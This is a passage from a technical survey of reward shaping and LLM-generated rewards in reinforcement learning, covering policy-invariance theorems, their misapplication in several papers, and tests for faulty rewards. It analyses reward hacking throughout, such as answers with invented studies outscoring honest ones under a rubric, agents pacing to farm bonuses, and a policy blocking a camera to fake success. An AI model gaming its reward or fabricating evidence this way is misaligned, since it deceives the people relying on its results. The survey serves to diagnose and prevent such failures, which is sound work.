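In one case from the largest category, a report on entering a new market treated the whole market as the firm's revenue and recommended entering immediately. It scored 0.68, against 0.32 for the better report, because the rubric covered only the calculation of the market's size. Another rubric required named studies with sample sizes, but no such trials had addressed the question. An answer with invented studies scored 0.69, while one that correctly reported the lack of trials scored 0.14.

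Requiring more content would do little about the most common failure, since almost no exploits succeeded by omitting something the rubric should have required. Even so, about four fifths of the criteria added in repairs were positive because, as Dai and colleagues explain, a repaired rubric usually requires the correct statement in place of the wrong one.

The percentages describe only the failures that this procedure can find. If the judge and the model that compares the answers both accept an invented study, their verdicts match and the system records no exploit. The 17 per cent of cases with no reward failure are false alarms. The comparison model tended to favour longer or tidier answers and couldn't check statutes or arithmetic. In one tax case, it chose an answer with the wrong threshold over one with the correct figures. On PRBench, false alarms rose from 19 per cent of cases in the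 first half of training to 30 per cent in the second. A repair based on a false alarm can make a sound rubric worse, so Dai and colleagues recommend verifying each suspected exploit before changing the rubric.

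## Rewards that cannot change the optimal policy

Koo et al. and Chu both claimed that their rewards left the optimal policies unchanged, but neither reward met the conditions of the theorem behind the claim. The theorem allows the potential Φ to come from almost any source, so an engineer can ask a language model for a potential instead of a reward, or convert another kind of signal into a potential.

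### Potentials written by a language model

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, take the first route. Their language model reads a description of the task and the starting state and writes a list of up to 12 subgoals, such as going to a key. It also rates, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal g. The potential and the shaping reward are

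Φ(s, g) = c × rating(s, g)

shaping reward = γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g)

where c sets the strength. The policy sees the current subgoal along with the state. Hounwanou and colleagues argue that the ratings can be wrong in any state without changing the optimal policies, which is more than Text2Reward or Eureka can promise.

The published formula doesn't quite achieve this, because both terms use the old subgoal. When the agent completes g and moves on to g', it receives γΦ(s', g), but the next step subtracts Φ(s', g'). The two no longer cancel, and the difference is a bonus for completing the subgoal.

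This bonus can change the optimal policy. In the three-step corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose the first subgoal is useless and completing it takes one extra step there and one back. The detour lowers the true return from 0.81 to 0.66. If c is 1, and the rating is 1 for the completed subgoal and 0 for the next one, the leftover bonus is worth 0.9, so the detour becomes the better choice. Useless subgoals are common in practice. When Hounwanou and colleagues had the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model plan 20 small grid-world tasks, its plans averaged eight subgoals, of which 5.3 matched nothing in the plans people had written.

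Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s', g') − Φ(s, g), restores the cancellation. But whenever the agent completes a subgoal, the potential then drops from about c to 0, which guides the agent poorly. A potential that also counted the subgoals already completed would avoid the drop.

Hounwanou and colleagues checked their theorem on a task with three states and four possible policies, using potentials as large as 20 times the task reward. The same policy was optimal every time. However, the task has no subgoals, so this check could not reveal the problem. The check also left a non-zero potential in the final state. With Φ = 1 everywhere, the best policy's return fell from 0.9 to 0.71, whereas it would have fallen to −0.1 with a final potential of zero. The non-zero final potential did not change which policy was optimal because the task can end in only one way. The published algorithm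 does not set the potential to zero when an episode ends, so it could recreate the trapdoor problem in a task that can also end in failure.

Their only training experiment did not use the shaping reward. Rating the states would have taken about two calls to the language model per step, or weeks of computation on their hardware, so they set c to 0. The policy received only the subgoals, in a grid world where the agent must find a key and open a door. After 30,000 steps it succeeded 9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for plain PPO. Each method was run with three seeds, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The agent never got past its first subgoal, because the program that detected completed subgoals searched for phrases like "pick up", while the language model had written instructions about turning left to face a wall.

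Nobody has yet shown that these potentials speed up learning. Rating each state once on arrival and reusing that rating on departure would halve the calls to the language model. It would also make the terms cancel exactly, even when the model rates the same state differently on different occasions.

### Potentials that change during training

A potential may also change because the system keeps improving it as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the theorem to this case by adding the time of each visit:

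shaping reward = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t' are the times at which the learner arrived in s and s'. Each step subtracts the potential that the current state had when the learner arrived there, even if the potential has changed since. So the sum telescopes as before and leaves −Φ(s₀, t₀).

A learner can settle on a policy while the potential is still changing, though some researchers had believed otherwise. The proof doesn't require the potential to settle, and Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated the result with random potentials that never stopped changing.

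The timing of the score lookups matters, though. Suppose a novelty score is 0.5 for every cell of the corridor except the one the learner occupies, where it drops to 0 on arrival. A program might mistakenly look up the next cell's score before the move and the current cell's score after the drop. Every move then gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. Pacing forever earns 4.5, while walking straight to the goal earns 1.67, including the goal reward. If the program instead records each cell's score on arrival and reuses it on departure, pacing earns no more than any other route that misses the goal.

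The same error can occur in learners that store transitions and train on them later. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the system recalculates Φ(s') with the current potential but keeps the old Φ(s), the terms no longer match and the proof fails. If it recalculates both, each update uses a valid fixed potential, but the learner must solve a series of differently shaped tasks. The theorem doesn't establish whether it will learn well under those conditions.

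Devlin and Kudenko also prove that a changing potential, unlike a fixed one, is not equivalent to different starting values in a Q-learning table, since starting values cannot reflect later changes in the potential. A changing potential can therefore influence exploration throughout training. The guarantee still requires the learner to choose actions by their relative values alone. With several learners, shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no learner can gain by changing only its own, though it may affect which equilibrium they reach.

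### Paying back a bonus

Curiosity bonuses, which reward unfamiliar states, are usually not differences in a potential, and neither is most reward code. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for converting such bonuses so that they no longer affect which policies are optimal. The method applies only to tasks with episodes, because it needs each episode to have a last step.

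Let b_t be the bonus at step t of an episode with N steps, numbered from 0, and let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t onwards. In Bahrpeyma's account, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) uses the potential

Φ_t = −U_t before the end, and Φ_N = −U_0/γᴺ at the end

On every step but the last, γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t equals U_t − γU_{t+1}, which is the learner's usual bonus b_t. On the last step the learner receives b_{N−1} − U_0/γᴺ⁻¹. The subtracted term cancels all the bonuses from the episode, and dividing by γᴺ⁻¹ makes up for discounting, so the discounted total is zero for every episode. The final potential is not zero here, but it still serves the only purpose of the terminal condition, which is to make the total the same whatever the learner does.

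PBIM can repair the faulty bonus of 0.5 per forward step in the corridor. Suppose episodes last at most ten steps. A learner that walks straight to the goal receives 0.5, then 0.5, then 1 + 0.5 − 1.67 = −0.17, for a discounted total of 0.81, the same as its true return. A learner that paces until time runs out gets a total of 0. But the step into the goal now has a negative reward, so the learner must learn that the last step cancels the bonuses however the episode ends.

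Long episodes make this harder. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a repayment of about 23,000 on the last. Generalised reward matching (GRM), from the same paper, allows earlier repayment:

b'_t = b_t − Σ_{i≤t} γ^{i−t} m(t, i) b_i

Here m(t, i) is the fraction of bonus i that GRM cancels at step t. The fractions for each bonus must sum to 1 by the end of the episode. Cancelling a bonus of 1 on the next step requires subtracting only 1.01 at γ = 0.99. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM includes every potential-based shaping reward.

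Both methods require that a bonus not depend on actions the learner takes after receiving it. Partway through an episode, the learner has collected some bonuses, and the method will later subtract corresponding amounts from its reward. If nothing the learner does now can change those amounts, those amounts can't affect which action is best. But if a later action could change the size of an earlier bonus, the learner would have a reason to choose actions that keep the subtraction small. Koo and colleagues' token rewards violate this condition because they are computed by dividing the score after the whole response is complete.

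Reward code usually meets the condition, since most programs read only the current state and action. An engineer could therefore add the output of a program like Eureka's to the sparse reward and subtract it from the learner's later rewards. The published tests of this conversion used curiosity bonuses, not generated code. Bahrpeyma reports that unconverted bonuses led learners to suboptimal policies in grid worlds with sparse rewards. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), an earlier paper on PBIM, claims that conversion prevented this kind of reward hacking and sped up training "in some circumstances".

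### Corrections from the learner's own estimates

Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), a later method from the same group, adjusts the bonus only when the bonus would change the ranking of the actions. According to Bahrpeyma, the learner keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. If an action's estimated task reward is below the current policy's average, ADOPS lowers its bonus just enough to keep the action's combined value below the average combined value for that state. If the estimated task reward is at or above the average, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep the combined value at or above its average.

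Suppose that in some state the average task value is 1 and the average bonus value is 0.5, for a combined 1.5. One action has a task value of 0.8, an immediate bonus of 0.6 and discounted later bonuses worth 0.4. Its combined value of 1.8 would make it attractive despite its lower task value. ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 0.3 from the bonus, which brings the action's combined value just below 1.5.

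ADOPS needs no final repayment, works in tasks without episodes, and allows the total bonus to depend on what the learner does. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, ADOPS kept the benefit of the curiosity bonus, while the earlier conversions did no better than a learner without shaping. Before the learner has found any reward, every action has the same estimated task value, so ADOPS does not lower any bonus.

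ADOPS's guarantee is also weaker because it depends on the learner's estimates and assumes that training ends in a stable policy. Shaping with a potential preserves the optimal policy even if the learner's estimates are wrong. ADOPS, however, may reduce the bonus for an action that only looks bad because the learner hasn't yet found the large reward it leads to.

Bahrpeyma also reviews 2025 work by Lidayan and colleagues, in which the potential can depend on everything the learner has experienced. If such a potential is bounded and never falls during training, the learner's optimal behaviour under the shaped reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to optimal under the original reward. One such potential is the share of rooms the learner has entered. It rewards exploration until the learner has entered every room, and after that no policy can gain anything from it.

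### The final potential in language-model training

Chu's claim of policy invariance failed because the potential of a finished response was not zero. Two other papers from 2026 make the same claim, but only one of them uses a potential that is zero for finished responses.

Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, handle this correctly. They train a small controller that decides what a language-model agent does next, choosing among operations such as retrieving information, drafting, checking, revising and submitting. The language model itself does not change. The task score G arrives only at the end. Their theorem allows a different potential at each step, requires the last one to be zero, and uses no discounting:

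expected shaped return = expected G − expected Φ₀(s₀)

The subtracted term does not depend on the policy. A bonus for an action, however, can change the optimal policy. For example, if submitting at once scores 1 and checking leads to a score of 0, a bonus above 1 for checking makes checking optimal.

The experiments did not test shaping, because every potential was zero. A valid potential would have made no difference, because the method scores each attempt as a whole and subtracts the average score for attempts at the same task, which all start in the same state.

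The controller learned to check its work more often without a bonus for checking. Across six kinds of task, the number of episodes with a check before submission rose from 1 to 113 out of 1,080. On retail tasks adapted from the τ-bench benchmark, accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points, while forcing a check before every submission raised it by only 0.1. The number of checks is therefore a poor proxy for the task score. But the same scoring procedure produced both the training reward and the accuracy figures, so these gains could partly reflect flaws in the scorer.

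Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim the same guarantee for a reward that doesn't have it. They train a model to score the quality of a written chain of reasoning, using pairs of chains that both reach the correct answer. They then combine this score q, which lies between 0 and 1, with the verifier's result v (1 or 0):

reward = v × (0.8 + 0.2q)

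In their proof, the potential of a partial response is its quality score if the final answer is correct, and zero otherwise. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the quality score of the finished response. They treat this remainder as harmless, but it is the final potential, which the theorem requires to be zero. The potential also depends on an answer the model has not yet written, so it isn't a function of the state.

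Combining a verifier's reward with a quality score can change which policies are optimal. For example, if two correct responses have quality scores of 0.3 and 0.9, the verifier gives both 1, so a policy that always writes either one is optimal. The combined reward gives them 0.86 and 0.98, so only the second response can be optimal.

A weaker guarantee does hold. Every correct answer earns at least 0.8 and every wrong one earns 0, so if the model can learn to answer a question correctly every time, the best policy under the combined reward does so. A less capable model may face a trade-off. Suppose one style of reasoning is right 90 per cent of the time with a quality score of 0.2, and another is right 80 per cent of the time with a score of 0.95. Their average rewards are 0.756 and 0.792, so training favours the less accurate style. A policy's average reward always lies between 0.8 times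 its accuracy and its full accuracy, so the policy with the highest reward must be at least 80 per cent as accurate as the most accurate one available.

Accuracy in fact improved. The table gives averages, in per cent, over five benchmarks of science and general reasoning and five of mathematics:

| Model | Science and general, verifier only | Science and general, combined reward | Mathematics, verifier only | Mathematics, combined reward |
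|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9 | 31.1 | 44.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9 | 31.8 | 20.4 | 24.2 |

Zhang and colleagues trained with GRPO, so the quality score let the learner distinguish between responses in groups where every response was correct. If the final potential had been zero, the shaping would have had no effect, as in Chu's case. The gains therefore depend on a preference among correct answers that, according to the proof, does not exist.

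### What the guarantee leaves open

Because a valid potential shifts the returns of all policies by the same amount, it also preserves the best policy that a small network can represent. But it can still change the course of training. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, for example by steering exploration away from the useful part of the task. Their numerical check could not show this because it calculated the returns of four known policies without any learning. If training is limited, a learner that would eventually recover may stop at a policy that never reaches the goal.

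Changes that are irrelevant in theory can still affect how well a neural network learns. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential measurably affected how well shaping worked. With γ = 0.99, adding 100 to the potential of every state except the final one lowers the reward by 1 on each ordinary step and by 100 on the last. The discounted total changes by the same amount for every policy, but the network has to predict values around −100 accurately enough to pick up the effect of a goal reward of 1.

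Standard training code can also break the cancellation, because some programs clip every reward to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose a potential rises by 1 on each of five steps up a ladder and falls by 5 when the learner jumps off. Without discounting, the shaping rewards for one round trip add up to 0, but clipping reduces the penalty for the jump from 5 to 1, so each round trip earns 4. The learner can then keep collecting reward by climbing and jumping forever. Clipping the task reward before adding the shaping avoids this loop, although it may alter the task.

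Normalisation can have similar effects. Dividing all rewards by the same fixed number is harmless. If the number changes during an episode, the amount added on entering a state may no longer match the amount subtracted on leaving it. Subtracting the average shaping reward at each step is also risky, because it adds a constant to every step's reward. If the average is −0.05, the learner gains an extra 0.05 per step and has a reason to make episodes longer.

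GRPO's normalisation also affects rewards like that of Zhang and colleagues. If half the responses in a group are correct and the verifier is the only reward, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all the responses are correct, and half earn 0.98 and half 0.86, dividing by the small standard deviation again gives +1 and −1. A difference in style in the second group therefore counts as much as the difference between right and wrong does in the first, even though the formula gives quality a weight of only 0.2.

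Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy even when the original reward is mistaken. In Eureka's humanoid task, the metric rewarded forward progress, but most of the students preferred a slower run. If forward progress is the reward, the fastest gait remains optimal whatever potential is added. Likewise, if a rubric gives its highest score to an answer with invented studies, that answer remains optimal after shaping, and a well-chosen potential may help the model find it sooner.

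## Testing a generated reward against the task

Most generated rewards are not guaranteed to be policy-invariant, so the engineer has to check them for faults. The quickest checks take seconds and need no training, but the most informative ones need trained policies.

### Running the code

Language models often write programs that crash, for example because they use a variable the simulator does not have. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) run each new reward program on dummy inputs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that permits only a few basic functions. If the program crashes, the language model is given the error message and up to three more tries.

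In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) prefer to discard a program that crashes and request a new one rather than have the model repair it, because a repair may also change the logic of the reward. Their system, CARD, also labels every variable in the prompt with its type. Across 12 robot tasks, 12 per cent of CARD's programs crashed, compared with 17 per cent of Eureka's and 48 per cent of Text2Reward's. Language to Rewards, which uses a fixed template, had the lowest rate, at 6 per cent.

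A reward program that runs can still be wrong. If it treats an angle in radians as degrees, it returns the wrong number but raises no error. If it divides by the distance to the goal, it may work on every dummy input and fail only when the robot reaches the goal. An engineer can catch some of these mistakes by running the program on a few states whose correct rewards are known, such as one at the goal and one far away.

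### Ranking stored trajectories

A stronger check uses recorded trajectories with known outcomes. The engineer computes the return each trajectory would have received under the new reward and checks whether the successful ones have higher returns than the failed ones.

Suppose a reward gives 1 for success and 0.02 for every step. A success in 10 steps earns 1.2, while a failure that lasts 100 steps earns 2.0, so the failure ranks higher. The success would rank higher only if the bonus were below 1/90, or about 0.011 per step.

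The result also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99 the failure still scores higher than the success, 1.27 to 1.10, but at γ = 0.95 the success scores higher, 0.79 to 0.40. The check should therefore use the same discount factor as the learner.

CARD applies a test of this kind before each new training run. It compares successful and failed trajectories from earlier runs, and if the new reward ranks the successful trajectory higher in fewer than 80 per cent of the comparisons, it skips the training and sends the language model feedback that the ranking is wrong. The first reward goes to training untested because there are no trajectories yet. The test also cannot be used on later rewards until the learner has succeeded at least once.

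However, CARD compares the average reward per step. Sun and colleagues chose this because episodes often end on success, which lets long failures accumulate more reward. In the example above, the success averages 0.12 per step and the failure 0.02, so the faulty reward passes. But the learner maximises the total, which is higher for wandering. Without discounting, a constant bonus per step raises every average by the same amount, so the test can't detect it. The test can also reject a sound reward. A penalty of 1 per step until success correctly gives the quick attempt a higher total, −10 against −100, but both attempts average −1.

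CARD's rewards matched or beat expert-written rewards on 10 of the 12 tasks, and were clearly better on three of those. A search took three GPT-4 queries and about 14,000 tokens, compared with 96 queries and 663,000 tokens for Eureka. The ranking test's contribution is less clear. Removing its feedback lowered performance on the three tasks where Sun and colleagues tried this, but so did removing either of the other two kinds of feedback, which describe the training run and individual trajectories. On the door-unlocking task, the ranking feedback led GPT-4 to add a large reward for success, and the success rate then rose sharply.

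### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Success and failure are a coarse ranking, and a person can often say which of two failures was worse. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how well a reward agrees with such judgements. Their trajectory alignment coefficient is a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b:

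coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. The reward's ranking is based on each trajectory's total discounted return, so the wandering failure in the example would give −1.

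The coefficient can also compare rankings that include gambles. Suppose a reward for driving gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car, but a designer who looked only at single trips would miss this disagreement. The two rankings of the four options agree on five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of 4/6, or 0.67.

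A sparse reward can score below 1 even if it is exactly what the designer wants. Suppose a person ranks two successes above two failures, with no ties. A reward of 1 or 0 ties the successes with each other and the failures with each other, so P is 4, X is 2 and the coefficient is 0.82. A denser reward could score higher by ordering the failures, although the designer may not care about that order.

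Comparing trajectories from different starting points causes another problem, because potential-based shaping shifts each return by −Φ(s₀), which depends on the start. In the corridor with Φ set to −0.5 times the distance, a trajectory that starts three steps away and runs forever without reaching the goal has a shaped return of 1.5, the same as one that starts next to the goal and reaches it. If the potential were twice as steep, the failure would have the higher return, 3 to 2, although the shaping would still not change which policies are optimal. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping of this kind leaves the coefficient unchanged only if both trajectories in each pair have the same starting conditions.

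They tested how many trajectories a person needs to rank, using a small version of the food-and-water world in which Singh, Lewis and Barto had searched for rewards. They used the task metric in place of a person, computed coefficients for 54 rewards on samples of different sizes, and compared these with the coefficients from 1,200 trajectories. The average correlation was 0.83 for samples of 12 trajectories, 0.93 for 25 and 0.98 for 100. The samples deliberately mixed poor, middling and good attempts.

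In one study, 11 people who work on reinforcement learning chose between two rewards at a time for this world. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93 per cent of the time when they also saw the coefficients. But in 11 of the 12 pairs, one reward led to an average score below 2 and the other to about 30 or more. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people avoid a disastrous reward, but provides little evidence about whether it helps them choose between two decent ones.

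In a harder follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All 11 could see the returns for each pair of recorded landings, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the pad 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the groups were very small. The published standard error implies that, in the group without the coefficient, one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did.

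Participants with the coefficient still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also automated the tuning. They replaced the count of agreements with a differentiable function of the difference in returns, so that an optimiser could tune the weights. On three simulated tasks, the resulting rewards did at least as well as those from the usual method of learning from preferences. But once an optimiser has fitted a reward to a set of pairs, a high coefficient on those pairs is no longer evidence that the reward is good, and the engineer needs new pairs to test it.

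### Distances between rewards

If the engineer trusts one reward, such as the sparse reward for success, a program can compare the generated reward with it directly. One measure is the correlation between the two over many transitions, which Ma and colleagues used to compare Eureka's rewards with human ones. But harmless shaping can change this correlation completely, as it did in the corridor.

Take a world with two states, A and B, in which the agent can move anywhere or stay put. The true reward is 1 for every arrival in B. Now add shaping with a potential of 2 in A and 0 in B, at γ = 0.9:

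| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two columns of numbers have a correlation of −0.37. The last column comes from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, whose EPIC distance first converts each reward to a canonical form:

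C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

Here S and S' are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random. If shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R, the average reward for leaving s' falls by Φ(s') and the average for leaving s falls by Φ(s), apart from a constant. The formula adds γ times the first average and subtracts the second, so the potentials cancel, and the last term removes the constant.

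EPIC then computes the correlation ρ of the two canonical forms and turns it into the Pearson distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. In the table, the raw rewards are 0.83 apart, but their EPIC distance is 0.

Gleave and colleagues also tried comparing rewards by correlating their returns over whole episodes. For a point moving along a line, this gave a distance of 0.56 between a sparse reward and a shaped version of it, because the starting position varied, as in the corridor. EPIC correctly gave a distance of 0. It also distinguished two grid-world rewards that have the same optimal policy when every move succeeds. When the agent might slip, the optimal policy for one of them detours around a cliff. Training a policy in the grid without slipping would have shown no difference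 between the rewards.

### From distance to regret

A distance is useful if it limits how badly things can go. Regret is the true return that an agent loses by following the generated reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that for optimal policies

regret ≤ 16K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the sample covers the transitions made by the two optimal policies. For every transition, K times its probability in the sample must be at least its probability under either policy. With K = 1, a reward of size 1 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 allows a regret of up to 16. With a uniform sample over 1,000 states and 4 actions, K is guaranteed only to be at most 4 million, so the bound may be far too loose to use.

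Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out another weakness. The size of a reward can be large even if all policies get similar returns, for example because of heavy shaping, and the bound may then exceed the entire range of returns. Their STARC distances remove this problem. They cancel shaping, and also changes that leave each action's expected reward the same, such as paying 2 half the time instead of 1 every time. They then rescale both rewards to the same size and measure how far apart they are. Suppose the generated reward ranks policy 2 at least as high as policy 1. Then switching from policy 1 to policy 2 satisfies

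loss of true return ≤ U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance

where U is a constant for the environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so a large distance means that some such switch really does lose a lot. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. EPIC has neither bound when regret is measured against the range of returns.

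The theorems assume a finite number of states and actions. In 49,152 comparisons of random rewards in small random worlds, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, against 0.78 for EPIC. For a simulated robot arm with continuous states, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping, where the correct value is 0, and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward, where the correct value is 2. They suspect that the noise never cancels because the calculation adds up absolute values. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly but were too inaccurate for an engineer to use alone to accept or reject a reward.

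Even an exact distance measures only whether a reward is faithful to the true objective. A sparse reward and a well-shaped version of it are at distance 0, although one may be far easier to learn from. The bonus that helped Sorg and colleagues' forgetful foraging agent find worms ranks policies very differently from a reward for worms alone. A large distance is therefore a reason to examine the reward more closely, but it doesn't prove that the reward will fail with a limited learner.

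### Which transitions the sample contains

All these measures depend on the data used to compute them. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, in a maze where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a larger reward than the goal does. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on data from random actions and 0.00005 on data from an expert, because neither often went near the spot. Yet agents trained on Mirage did much worse, with an average return of −30, against −5 for agents trained on the true reward. A mixture of random and expert behaviour covered more of the maze and gave a distance of 0.40.

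Sparse rewards make the choice of data even more important, because they are nearly constant. If the sample contains no success, the sparse reward never varies and the correlation is undefined. Suppose that one transition in 10,000 is a success worth 1, and that the generated reward is the sparse reward plus an unrelated term with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both rewards are already in canonical form, their correlation is 0.10 and their distance is 0.67, close to the value for unrelated rewards. If one transition in ten is a success, the same two rewards have a correlation of 0.95 and a distance of 0.16. Neither distance shows whether the added term does any harm.

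EPIC's canonical form pairs states at random, so it also needs rewards for impossible transitions, such as a cube jumping across the table in a single step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is not trained on such transitions and gives inaccurate values for them. Reward code has a similar problem if, for example, it computes speed from the distance between two positions. DARD, the alternative in that paper, uses the environment's actual transitions, as STARC does.

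### Comparing two curves during training

Once training starts, the engineer can plot the shaped return and the task metric F side by side. In the example with a reward of 0.02 per step, an agent that learns to wander will raise its shaped return from 1.2 to 2.0 while its success rate falls to zero. Wang and colleagues automate this check on short trial runs, though their version raises false alarms on some tasks.

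A low F can mean either that the reward is faulty or that the learner has failed to optimise it. Scoring a recorded success from the same start with the generated reward can help distinguish the two. In this example, the success earns 1.2. A learner that has reached only 0.3 and never succeeds has not yet learned to optimise the reward. If it has reached 2.0 without ever succeeding, the reward is at fault because it scores failure above success. If the generated reward and F rise together during training, the reward has worked so far.

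### Scoring finished policies

The most direct test is to train policies on the final reward and score them on F. But the search has usually used F many times already, which biases the winning score upward. If 80 rewards all lead to policies that succeed half the time, and the search scores each on 25 episodes, the best score will average about 0.74 by luck alone. LARGE's rewards for satellite routing may have scored best in their short trials for this reason.

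Testing the winning policy on new episodes corrects for luck in the original test. Correcting for luck in training also requires new training runs with fresh seeds. For the spacecraft rewards, Muslimani and colleagues trained policies with each reward using five seeds, took five versions of the policy from near the end of each run and tested each version on five episodes, for 125 landings per reward. Using several late versions avoids reporting only the best moment of an unstable run.

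A reward can also suit one learner or one environment too closely. In their earlier study, Muslimani and colleagues therefore scored every reward with three learning algorithms and 18 settings of each. One of the better rewards averaged 39 with a standard deviation of 39, so a single setting could have made it look excellent or useless. Testing a reward in environments that the search didn't use can similarly show whether it suits one environment too closely. The validation environments in GERS can't be used for this test, because GERS selects policies by their scores there.

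Fresh seeds and environments can't correct a flaw in F. The search can exploit such a flaw because it in effect trains on F, just as the policy trains on the reward. Suppose F uses a camera to check whether a drawer is open, and one candidate reward in a hundred leads to a policy that blocks the camera and gets a perfect score. An engineer who tries one reward has a 1 per cent chance of getting that policy, while a search that tries 80 has a 55 per cent chance of finding it at least once, and will then select it. The policy will still get a perfect score on new seeds, because blocking the camera works every time.

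The engineer therefore also has to check behaviour that F does not measure, by watching videos or recording quantities such as energy use, contact forces and damage to nearby objects. People who watched Eureka's humanoid run preferred a gait that scored lower on F. These checks remain independent only while the search does not use them. If the engineer discards every reward whose policy uses too much energy and searches again, energy use becomes part of the selection. Held-out environments also become part of it if the engineer repeatedly uses them to choose between finalists.

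### Behaviour that nobody has recorded

In the example with 0.02 per step, suppose every failure on record ended within 50 steps because the robot fell over. These failures earn at most 1.0, so every success ranks above every failure and the trajectory alignment coefficient for those pairs is 1. As the robot learns to keep its balance, it can wander for more than 60 steps and earn more than it would for a quick success under the same reward. The test did not reveal this problem because it included no failures that long.

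Adding more old trajectories does not solve this. Skalse and colleagues explain that a test set can establish a reward's accuracy only on similar data, and optimising the reward moves the agent away from that data. The agent seeks whatever earns the most reward, including any transition that the reward overvalues. Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including training a policy and watching it, can predict only what happens on the transitions it visits.

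An engineer can narrow the gap by adding each new policy's trajectories to the collection and ranking them again, as CARD does, but this finds a loophole only after some policy has used it. The engineer could also attack the reward deliberately, as Dai and colleagues' adversary does with rubrics, by training a policy to collect as much shaped reward as possible without succeeding at the task. This may find a loophole sooner. The reward has a loophole if this policy earns more than a typical successful trajectory, but a stronger learner might find one even if this policy doesn't.

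## Failures observed in generated rewards

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote a reward that gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5 per cent of the time.

That reward encouraged the wrong behavior. Other generated rewards fail because they give the learner nothing to learn from, or because the code misreads the environment. Sometimes the reward improves the task metric F as intended, but F leaves out something that people wanted. These four causes call for different remedies, and the evidence is much stronger for some remedies than for others.

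### Rewards written in one attempt

Wang and colleagues tested generated rewards on 13 tasks. Nine came from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The other four used MuJoCo robots, two reaching for a target and two running or hopping. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards, and PPO trained the policies. Nearly every result used ten seeds, each with a new reward program.

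The table gives average success rates, in per cent, over the last 100 training episodes. The one-shot rewards are the language model's first attempts. For the refined rewards, the model could revise its code up to three times after short trial runs.

| Task | No shaping | One-shot | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
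| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| FetchReach (robot arm) | 6.5 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 |

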